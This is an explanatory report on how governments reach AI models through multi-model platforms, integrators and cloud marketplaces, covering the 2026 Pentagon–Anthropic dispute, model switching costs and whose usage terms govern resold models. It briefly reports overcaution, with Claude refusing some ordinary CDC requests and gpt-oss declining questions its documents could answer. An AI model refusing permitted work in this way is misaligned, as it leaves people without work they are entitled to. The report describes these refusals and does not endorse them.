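# Multi-model platforms and defense integrators that make AI models interchangeable for government

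## How governments reach AI models through intermediaries

Governments often obtain AI models through intermediaries instead of buying them from *model developers*, the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies train large language models, which produce text, code and analysis in answer to written requests. A cloud company may run a model on its own computers and rent out access through a *cloud marketplace*, a service that offers models from several developers, such as Amazon Bedrock. An *integrator*, a contractor such as the data-software company Palantir, may build a model into a larger system for a government customer. Some agencies run their own portals. A *multi-model platform* is any product or portal that offers several developers' models through one interface, and the *platform owner* is the cloud company, integrator or agency that runs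 it.

These arrangements raise the questions of how difficult and expensive it is for a government to replace one model with another, and who decides what officials may do with a model once they have it. Both questions became urgent in the United States in February 2026, when the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from their systems after the company refused to drop two restrictions on its use.

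### The chain of contracts

Suppose an analyst at the US Department of Defense (which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) wants a summary of two hundred reports on a foreign port. The analyst types the request into Palantir's software. The software gathers the reports the analyst is cleared to read, adds them and some instructions to the request, and sends it all to a copy of Claude on Amazon's servers. Claude generates a summary, and Amazon's service returns it to Palantir's software, which displays it. Anthropic trained Claude but takes no part in the exchange.

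In the simplest version of this chain, each company signs only with its neighbors. Anthropic lets Amazon host Claude and sell access to it. Palantir buys computing power and access to Claude from Amazon. Palantir also signs with the Pentagon as the *prime contractor*, the firm responsible to the government for the whole job. The analyst can therefore use Claude without any contract between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Real deals vary, and an integrator may also have an agreement with the developer.

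That gap matters because a contract ordinarily binds only the parties to it. If the analyst breaks Anthropic's *usage policy*, its written rules on what customers may do with Claude, Anthropic cannot hold the Pentagon to a promise the Pentagon never made. It has to rely on *flow-down*, the practice of passing a contract term along the chain from one party to its suppliers or customers. Anthropic must get Amazon to impose the policy on Palantir, and Palantir must then either write the policy into its government contract or promise to make sure its customer follows it. A rule fails if anyone in the chain leaves it out or weakens it. Flow-down also leaves enforcement to the integrator, which would have to discipline its own customer on behalf of a supplier.

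Claude reached the Pentagon through intermediaries. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner platforms since March 2025. The order also says those partners had agreed to a usage policy specific to Pentagon work. Other defense contractors sold the government products that included Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, later wrote in his complaints against Anthropic that the company's terms were in "their existing contract with our Prime contractor".

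Anthropic also had direct agreements with the government, so the two sides could negotiate without an intermediary. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year deal worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency.

Governments also impose terms on their suppliers, and can use them to exclude a developer with which they have no contract. When the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in March 2026, the order covered contracts with defense companies as well as the department's own systems, and contracting officers had to write the ban into current and future contracts. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out a less drastic option, in which an agency removes a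 subcontractor by negotiating a change to its contract with the prime contractor.

### Four powers over use

Control over a model's use is easier to trace as four separate powers, because different companies in the chain can hold them.

The power to *permit* is the authority to declare a use acceptable. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for Pentagon partners was looser than its commercial one and permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. A developer can also grant permission case by case. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A military has obvious reasons to dislike this arrangement. An *any-lawful-use clause* in a contract lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows,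 which removes the developer from these decisions.

To *forbid* a use is to rule it out, as a usage policy does. On its own, this power relies on someone else's promise to comply, and its value depends on whether anyone can detect a breach and act on it.

The power to *observe* how a model is used depends on seeing the requests and answers. An integrator's software handles both, so the integrator is well placed to keep records, as is the agency. A developer that can't see them has to ask how its model is being used. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive military operation. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that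 the episode was a misunderstanding, but the Pentagon cited the question as a reason to distrust the company.

The power to *stop* is the practical ability to prevent or end a use. A cloud host can switch off access, an integrator can stop offering a model, and an agency can block it with firewalls, as leaders at the Department of Homeland Security did to Anthropic's tools. A developer can also train its model to refuse. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own, cannot cut off copies that others already have.

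The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could prohibit uses of its model on the Pentagon's systems by contract, but could not monitor those uses or shut the model off.

### The 2026 dispute

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the company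 refused on February 26.

On February 27 President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered a *supply chain risk designation*, a finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation, dated March 3, rested on section 3252 of Title 10, which dates from 2010, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

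Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. It filed one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, where the 2018 Act sends such challenges (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026), and the other in the district court in San Francisco. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court blocked both February directives and the section 3252 designation. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation. Anthropic was then barred from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, MeriTalk reported, and defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work. On August 27, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on most of its claims. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation in a 2–1 vote.

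The two courts applied different definitions. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not fit that definition and that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on March 4, the day after the designation, to say a deal was "very close". The 2018 Act refers to "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. As Bot Mutiny reported, the D.C. Circuit majority read those words as not requiring a bad motive, and held that Anthropic's training of each new version of Claude was enough to create the risk. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older statute. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not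 for its views on regulation.

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy Claude, and Anthropic never asked for that. Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The dispute is over the further penalty of a section 4713 designation, which not only ends the Pentagon's own purchases but also excludes the developer from every contractor's work for the Pentagon. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If the majority's reading stands, a developer that insists on forbidding a use could lose both its direct and indirect sales to the Pentagon.

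This reading may be overturned, because Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

### Two claims and a rival

One claim about multi-model platforms is that they bring *switching costs* close to zero. A switching cost is the money, time and quality a customer loses by replacing one model with another. The technical argument relies on the *model gateway*, software that translates a standard request into the format each developer's model requires. With a gateway, an engineer might in principle replace Claude by changing a setting. Hegseth made a related point about the market when he told Anthropic on February 24 that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from".

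Having several vendors to choose from does not make switching quick or inexpensive, however, and the early evidence from the dispute is mixed. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract did move to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, though the court record doesn't show how much time or money the move took. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that their members needed to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts, but the associations were supporting Anthropic and also gave no totals. The government's own timetable is stronger evidence that switching can take time. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the President's directive, while the Pentagon, which had built Claude into working systems, got six months. Turning a model off can take an afternoon, but the Pentagon needs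 longer to get the same work done without it.

Rival models may also differ in ways that a gateway cannot eliminate. In April 2026, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while the government was still defending its ban on the company in court. The agencies would have had little reason to do so if they had regarded all leading models as interchangeable.

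The other claim is that intermediaries move control over how models are used from developers such as Anthropic to platform owners such as Palantir or Amazon. A platform owner chooses which models to offer, deals with the customer, often holds the records and can replace a developer whose terms cause trouble.

Control may instead pass to the government itself, because a customer as large as the Pentagon can dictate terms to everyone in the chain. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. An integrator that signs such a contract has little discretion over what an analyst may ask. It passes the government's terms on to its suppliers and looks for a developer that will accept them.

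When an agency runs its own portal, the government is also the platform owner, so both accounts predict the same result. Privately owned systems can show which account is right, especially where the company and its government customer have wanted different things. The answer may also differ from one power to another. For example, an integrator could keep the records and the ability to shut the system off, while the Pentagon alone decides which uses to permit.

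## What has to change when one model replaces another

Changing a gateway's settings does not update the prompts, agents and tests that people built around Claude. In a large organization, replacing them can cost more than replacing the connection to the model.

### How a model gateway works

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway that connects PayPal's staff and software to more than 100 models. Like a government agency, PayPal needs to use models from several developers, serve thousands of users with different permissions, and keep its data from leaking. A request passes through the gateway in five steps.

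1. An application sends a request that names a model and carries an internal credential. The request can be in any of several common formats, including OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's.
2. The gateway identifies the caller and looks up the model in a registry, which lists every approved model with its price, its location and the format it requires.
3. The gateway checks that the caller may use the model and has budget left. It also retrieves PayPal's credential for the company hosting the model, which the application never sees.
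4. An adapter translates the request into the host's format.
5. As the answer arrives, the gateway translates it back piece by piece. It counts the *tokens*, the word fragments by which developers charge, and records who used which model and at what price.

Every adapter in PayPal's gateway translates to and from one internal format, so five formats need only five adapters. Converting directly between the formats would take 20 converters, two for each pair. An administrator can add a model that uses a format the gateway already supports by entering its host, region and price, without a new code release. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) reports that staff at Fontys, a Dutch university, also add new providers without changing the software that users see. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds to each request.

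Adapters need maintenance, though, because developers' formats differ in more than layout. Google's Gemini, for example, attaches a signature to each *tool call* (a model's request for other software to do something, such as search a database) and requires that signature back on the next turn. Some agent software discards fields it does not recognize, which would break any task with several steps. PayPal's engineers got around this by putting the signature inside an identifier that the software has to return.

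Document retrieval usually runs alongside the gateway. A second, smaller model, the *embedding model*, converts each passage in a document collection into a list of numbers. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds their text to the request. The model that writes the answer receives only text, so an agency can replace it and keep the document index. Replacing the embedding model is riskier, because one embedding model's numbers can't be compared with another's and the agency has to process every document again. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that if the agency reprocesses only some of the documents, the database still returns results without an error.

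A gateway's operator is also well placed to observe and stop the use of a model. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), encryption usually ends at the gateway, so the operator can read prompts, tool calls and answers. A dishonest operator could also substitute a cheaper model and return a normal-looking reply. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports that commercial gateways typically don't disclose how they route requests, so users may not know which model answered them. An operator can choose to see less. The Fontys gateway, for example, records how much people use each model but not what they write.

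### What carries over

The table separates the parts of a typical system by what happens to them when another developer's model takes over.

| Part | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections and document index | Yes | They supply text, which any model can read |
| Access rights and budgets | Yes | The gateway applies them to users, though it needs an entry for the new model |
| User interface | Yes | It displays whatever text comes back |
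| Prompts | Often | Their authors worded them around one model's habits |
| Tool calling | Partly | Models make different mistakes and recover differently |
| Output parsers (software that extracts data from answers) | Partly | A small change in format can break them |
| Fine-tuned versions (models with extra training on the customer's examples) | No | The customer has to repeat the training on the new model |
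| User-built agents | Partly | They combine prompts, tools and parsers, often without tests |
| Test suites | Partly | The questions remain useful, but graders and pass marks need checking |
| Patterns of refusal | No | They come from each developer's training |

In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) measured how much code such changes take. Kim searched GitHub for changes people made to applications after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announced a model's retirement, and examined the files in 3,931 of them. Applications that only sent prompts to a model needed a median of 6 new lines. Those with agents or tools needed 63, those that retrieved documents 155, and those with fine-tuned models 693. In a smaller sample that two people checked by hand, the medians for the three more complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines.

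These figures probably understate the work of moving between developers. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model went to a different company's model, and lines of code don't capture time spent on testing. The study also offers only weak evidence on gateways. Just 3% of the changes were to code that already sent its requests through a gateway or similar layer. The median change there was 20 lines, compared with 8 in code without such a layer. Kim concludes that the layer makes the fix smaller. The medians alone don't establish this, but it may be right, since larger applications are probably more likely to have such a layer.

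Some of the failures were hard to notice. After the model behind one breed-identification tool was retired, the tool's error-handling code returned "Golden Retriever" to every user.

### Prompts and answers

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned prompts for one model and reused them unchanged on another. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B solved 68.7% of the problems with a prompt tuned for GPT-5 and 79.5% with one tuned for Llama itself. On the harder CodeContests problems, OpenAI's o3 solved 48.6% with a prompt tuned for the older GPT-4o and 56.4% after the researchers' software rewrote that prompt.

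That is a substantial loss, but Wang and colleagues measured it against the best prompt they could find for the new model. A customer replacing a model also wants to know whether the new system beats the old one. On CodeContests it easily did, because GPT-4o had solved only 5.5% of the problems. A much better model can make up for a poorly fitted prompt, but a customer that switches because of contract terms may have to accept a model that is no better than the old one.

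Other experiments have found smaller average losses, but with wide variation. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts between models on a 400-question reasoning test and found that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4%. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), a prompt tuned for the model Jev improved the play of all seven other models, while one tuned for Flash Lite made five of them worse. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the shortest version that still worked. Most of the shortened prompts also worked on other models, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five of the others. Engineers can therefore expect most prompts to keep working on a new model, but they can't tell which ones will without testing them all.

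A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some tasks. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 test questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a question as reliably worse if the chance of a correct answer fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose by 1.9 to 7.3 points on all three of their tests, but between 5.0% and 8.3% of the questions on each test became reliably worse. At similar rates, an agency with 200 workflows could see its average improve while a dozen workflows became less reliable.

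Xu and Wu also found that scores for following instructions fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict grading, but by only 0.04 points when the grader tolerated small differences in format. Nearly all of the decline came from those differences, which a human reader might accept but an output parser might reject. Both models came from OpenAI, so a customer can have this problem without changing developers.

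The most detailed account of a real replacement comes from the software company Verint. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Internal checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability ruled out many models before testing began, leaving eleven. Two open-weight OpenAI models failed because they couldn't reliably produce the XML format the product required. A Qwen model had similar trouble until the team added examples to its prompt.

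The team then compared correctness, speed and style, and ended with five acceptable models. It chose two because neither could handle both file processing and every region. On one of them, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the old prompt worked about as well as the versions that people and software had rewritten for that model. Testing and vetting were most of the work, and a gateway would have removed little of it.

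Replacing a model also changes how often the system declines to answer. On Verint's internal test, Claude 3 Haiku said it didn't know in 11.7% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the largest Qwen model. Verint prefers an admission of ignorance to a confident mistake, so the lower figure isn't necessarily better. *MuninAI* (2026), which tested several models in one research assistant, found that OpenAI's gpt-oss declined a third of the questions that the assistant's documents could answer, even after reading the right document. Refusals on policy grounds, like those the CDC got from Claude, also vary by developer, and an agency may not discover them until its staff make an unusual request.

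### Agents

An agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request for a tool, other software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to select the next step. The software around the model is its *harness*, which determines how it describes tools to the model, what happens after an error and when the work stops. A platform such as Palantir's supplies the harness as well as access to the model.

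*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 pairings of models and harnesses on three sets of tasks. On one set, 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in a harness called OpenHands but only 19 in another, PI. GPT-6 Astra did better in PI, solving 38 tasks there and 31 in OpenHands. An organization that replaced Claude with GPT-6 Astra but kept OpenHands would have dropped from 36 solved tasks to 31, while switching to PI as well would have raised the total to 38. Gaps of a few tasks could be due to chance, but Claude's drop from 36 to 19 is much harder to explain that way.

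Based on the logs, a possible cause is that models make different mistakes and each harness handles some better than others. The Chinese model Kimi K3 often tried to edit a file without supplying the new content. OpenHands, a harness that ends a run after repeated identical failures, ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this mistake. Kimi scored 11% in OpenHands and 29% on the same 63 tasks in openJiuwen, a harness that catches more of these errors.

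*When Agents Fail* (2026) likewise found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. There is also evidence that improvements to a harness carry over from one model to another. *MemoHarness* (2026) used GPT-5.3-Codex to develop an improved harness and then ran six other models in it without further tuning. All six improved, by 4 to 23 percentage points and by 10 on average, so a harness can help every model but help some much more than others. For simpler behavior, the differences between models may be small. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) gave three models the same stored instructions, and they complied 94% to 97% of the time.

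### How readily customers switch

If connecting to a new model were the main obstacle to switching, customers of a multi-model platform would switch often. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and usage data from OpenRouter, a commercial service that offers hundreds of models through one interface. The market as a whole changes quickly. The leading model usually stays in first place for only a few months, and none of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had existed in February.

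Individual firms shift their usage less. The share using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms still gave over 90% of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining usage as experimentation. On OpenRouter, most users of new Claude Sonnet models came from earlier Sonnet models, and few came from other developers' models.

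MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* calls it surprising that older models keep so many users when OpenRouter makes switching so easy. It suggests that experiments may be expensive, that customers may have built their applications around one model, or that the models may suit different work. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found the same persistence among open-weight models, where DeepSeek-V3 and R1 still led its sample after newer versions had appeared. It proposes that a version becomes a stable baseline once it has passed a customer's own tests. Usage data can't separate these explanations, and only expensive experiments and applications built around one model are switching costs.

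More recent figures show that large shifts do happen. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the top four US laboratories' closed models had a 23% share of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. In December 2025, closed models from all developers had held about 75%. But the four laboratories' traffic was still growing, so much of the shift may have come from new applications choosing cheaper models rather than existing ones switching. OpenRouter's customers also tend to be young software companies, and a government department with years of accumulated workflows is likely to move more slowly.

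### Adding up the cost

The evidence fits a simple formula:

*switching cost = fixed integration work + (work per workflow × number of workflows) + quality lost until the replacement catches up*

The fixed part is the work the customer does once, such as connecting the new model to its data, access controls and logs. The work per workflow is testing each prompt or agent and repairing those that fail. The last term is the loss from worse results in the meantime, like those the State Department got after it replaced Claude in its chatbot.

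Take an invented agency with 200 workflows, each of which needs 15 hours of testing and repair. That comes to 3,000 hours. Suppose the fixed work takes 4,000 hours without a platform and 100 hours with one. The platform then reduces the total from 7,000 hours to 3,100. It removes nearly all of the fixed work and none of the rest. The benefit depends heavily on the number of workflows:

| Workflows | Hours without a platform | Hours with a platform | Saving |
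|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4,300 | 400 | 91% |
| 200 | 7,000 | 3,100 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 34,000 | 30,100 | 11% |

These totals don't include the effects of lower-quality output. If staff spent two extra hours a month correcting the output of each of the 200 workflows, and the problem took three months to fix, the agency would lose another 1,200 hours with or without the platform. Government customers may also need security approval for the new model.

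The claim that platforms bring switching costs close to zero is roughly right for an agency with a simple chatbot and a few shared prompts, but wrong for one with thousands of AI agents. A successful platform may raise total switching costs over time because it makes new workflows easy to build, such as the Claude-based ones in Maven, the Pentagon's intelligence and targeting system.

Customers can reduce the work of moving each workflow by preparing in advance. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first move to a new model. The engineers then built a set of tests and a guide to rewriting prompts. They run the tests on the new model, rewrite the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. With this method, a move takes a couple of weeks. A platform owner could supply such tools to its customers, but it would need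 examples of correct answers for each workflow, which usually only the people who do the work can provide.

### What a refusal can cost

Switching costs also affect how firmly a developer can insist on its usage policy. When a developer forbids a use, the customer can accept the restriction or replace the model. The customer does better to replace it if the forbidden use is worth more to them than the switching cost plus the value of any lasting gap in quality between the old model and the best available replacement.

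If an hour of work at the invented agency costs $100, switching costs $700,000 without a platform and $310,000 with one, ignoring the temporary loss of quality. If the forbidden use is worth $500,000 to the agency and the replacement model is equally good, the agency leaves the developer if it has a platform and otherwise accepts the restriction. The developer can still keep an agency that has a platform if its model's lasting advantage is worth more than $190,000 to the agency. Judging by OpenRouter's record, such advantages may not last long, although the next leading model sometimes comes from the same developer.

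The limit holds only if another developer offers an adequate model and accepts the customer's terms, and if the customer has enough time to switch. If every capable developer forbade the same use, switching would not help. A customer that loses its model overnight has none of the model's work until a replacement is running, which is a far greater loss than a temporary drop in quality.

In Kim's data, projects given more notice were more likely to switch before the shutdown. After OpenAI gave a year's warning that it would close its Assistants service, only 13% of the changes came after the shutdown. With Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, 89% did. A customer can protect itself by keeping a second model tested and ready, which means doing part of the switching work before any dispute begins. Few projects in Kim's sample had done this, and only 16% of those that named a new model added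 a second provider alongside the first.

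## Whose terms govern a model bought from Microsoft, Amazon or Google

A government that rents a model from a cloud company may never have agreed to the developer's usage policy. In March 2026 the magazine WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI's policy banned military use. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to WIRED that Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting out OpenAI's models, became available to the US government in 2023 and was subject to Microsoft's terms of service.

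Customers who buy Claude from Amazon or Google, by contrast, have to accept Anthropic's terms as well as the cloud company's own. What a government may do with a model can therefore depend on where it bought the model.

### OpenAI's ban and Microsoft's customers

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) notes that this wording would seem to rule out any official use by the Pentagon, and that OpenAI would not say in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban.

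Microsoft began selling GPT-4 to defense customers in June 2023 (The Intercept, 2024), about seven months before OpenAI changed its policy. A Microsoft spokesperson did not tell WIRED exactly when the Pentagon got access, but said the service was not approved for top secret work until 2025. The claim that the Pentagon ran trials in 2023 still depends on WIRED's unnamed sources, but Microsoft has confirmed on the record that government customers could buy the models that year and whose rules applied.

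Microsoft had taken the same position two years earlier. In a presentation at a Pentagon AI training seminar in October 2023, a Microsoft employee listed "common" federal uses for OpenAI's tools. One suggestion was to use DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to create pictures for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders coordinate artillery and airstrikes. When The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed the presentation, Microsoft said this was only a potential use and that it had not begun such work. It added that if the Pentagon used any OpenAI tool through a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would apply.

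OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeous, replied that OpenAI's policies prohibited using its tools to develop weapons or injure people. She said that OpenAI had taken no part in Microsoft's pitch, had sold nothing to the Defense Department and had no evidence of such a use. Her statement and Microsoft's can both be true, since Microsoft could have sold OpenAI's models to the Pentagon itself. But Bourgeous did not say whether OpenAI's ban applied to Microsoft's customers.

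### Why Microsoft could apply its own rules

If an Army office had opened an account with OpenAI in the summer of 2023 to use GPT-4 for planning ammunition deliveries, it would have accepted OpenAI's usage policy. The work would almost certainly have broken the policy's ban on "military and warfare", and OpenAI could then have closed the account.

If the office bought GPT-4 through Azure instead, its contract was with Microsoft, so it agreed to follow Microsoft's rules and made no promises to OpenAI. If Microsoft had a license to offer the model as part of its own service, it did not need OpenAI to approve each customer. Microsoft openly promotes military uses of its AI, so it was unlikely to object to the office planning ammunition deliveries with GPT-4.

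OpenAI could have protected its ban with a flow-down clause requiring Microsoft to impose it on every customer. If the license had such a clause and Microsoft ignored it, OpenAI would have had a claim against Microsoft but not against the Army. If it had no such clause, the ban never applied to Azure customers. The companies' public statements don't show whether the license included the clause, but Microsoft's position makes sense only if the license let it set its own rules on military use. OpenAI also had reason to avoid a dispute with Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in it.

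The Pentagon probably evaded no rule, though Gizmodo's description of the arrangement as an apparent "workaround" fits the result. OpenAI created the weakness by publishing a broadly worded ban while a partner was selling the same models under different terms.

Microsoft controls Azure and, like any cloud company that writes its own terms, can also enforce them against a military customer. It later did so when it restricted an Israeli military unit's use of its services.

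### What OpenAI changed in January 2024

OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its policy in an unannounced rewrite. The new version prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later said that the company hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the change would allow discussions of such work.

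Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had worked with OpenAI researchers, argued that the old policy had plainly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the new policy could allow OpenAI to support military operations that did not directly involve weapons. The new wording might have permitted the ammunition deliveries in the example above, but it would still have prohibited designing the ammunition.

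Since Microsoft was already selling GPT-4 to defense customers, the change mattered most for OpenAI's own sales. It also brought the two companies' rules closer, although OpenAI still prohibited weapons work that Microsoft was willing to discuss. Sales through Microsoft kept growing. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer AI services to US defense and intelligence agencies in classified systems, and Fortune (2024) described GPT-4 as central to the partnership. US Africa Command, which runs US military operations across most of the continent, bought Azure services that included OpenAI's tools. It justified the purchase by stating that only Azure could meet its needs, according to The Intercept.

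### Who sells Claude on Amazon's and Google's marketplaces

On Amazon Bedrock, the seller of a model is often its developer. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists each model's seller in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Anthropic sells Claude, and the Canadian developer Cohere sells its own models. Anyone who uses Claude on Bedrock thereby enters a contract with Anthropic, even though AWS runs the computers and collects the payment.

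The August 2025 version of that contract requires the customer and its users to follow Anthropic's usage policy. The customer must also cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it uses Claude. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users has broken the policy. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice.

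AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed. Qwen is open-weight, and the additional terms for most of the models are the licenses that Alibaba published with them. A customer can use Claude and Qwen through the same interface and on the same bill, but it makes commitments to Anthropic when it uses Claude and needs no commercial agreement with Alibaba to use Qwen. A customer that replaces one with the other has to read new terms as well as retest its prompts.

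AWS adds its own rules to those of the developers. Its Responsible AI Policy, which also applies to third-party models, prohibits uses such as intentional disinformation and the violation of privacy rights, "including unlawful tracking, monitoring, and identification" (AWS, 2025). Because the policy lists only unlawful tracking and monitoring, it would not replace Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance of Americans, which was meant to cover surveillance that the law might allow.

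Google's marketplace, formerly called Vertex AI and now part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, works in much the same way. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that Anthropic's commercial terms, or another agreement with Anthropic, govern the use of Claude. Those terms make compliance with Anthropic's usage policy a condition of use, and customers must accept them before turning Claude on. According to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*, Anthropic also bars certain resellers, and customers whose Google accounts those resellers manage cannot accept the terms.

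Anthropic's direct contract with the holder of the cloud account gives it a stronger position than OpenAI had with the Pentagon in 2023, but the account holder may be a defense contractor rather than the Army. In that case, the standard Bedrock terms make the contractor responsible to Anthropic for what the Army's analysts do. Anthropic negotiated special terms for defense customers.

### Who sees the prompts

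Claude runs on Amazon's computers when a customer uses Bedrock and on Google's when a customer uses the Google marketplace. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that Anthropic therefore had no access to customers' content on either platform and received only totals. In its terms for Google's marketplace, Anthropic (2024) said that it used data such as each customer's usage volume to monitor compliance with its policy.

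Usage volume shows very little about whether a customer is complying with the terms. A sudden rise in an agency's usage could come from a surveillance program or from a backlog of pension claims. The contract allows Anthropic to ask the customer which it was, but Anthropic could not check the answer.

Anthropic tried to change this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it considered easier to misuse. To use it on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS share their prompts and the model's answers with Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and have people review some of them. Anthropic wanted the data because some misuse becomes visible only across many exchanges. AWS announced that customers' data would leave "AWS's data and security boundary", and that Anthropic would require 30-day retention for future models of similar or greater capability.

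The reaction showed how much customers had valued the old arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explains that Bedrock had passed many organizations' legal and security reviews because it promised to keep data inside AWS. Those organizations would now have to amend data-protection agreements and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that without its neutrality between customers and developers, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". A German customer called the requirement a deal breaker. The added legal work belongs to the fixed part of switching, and a gateway cannot reduce it because it results from a change in who may read the data.

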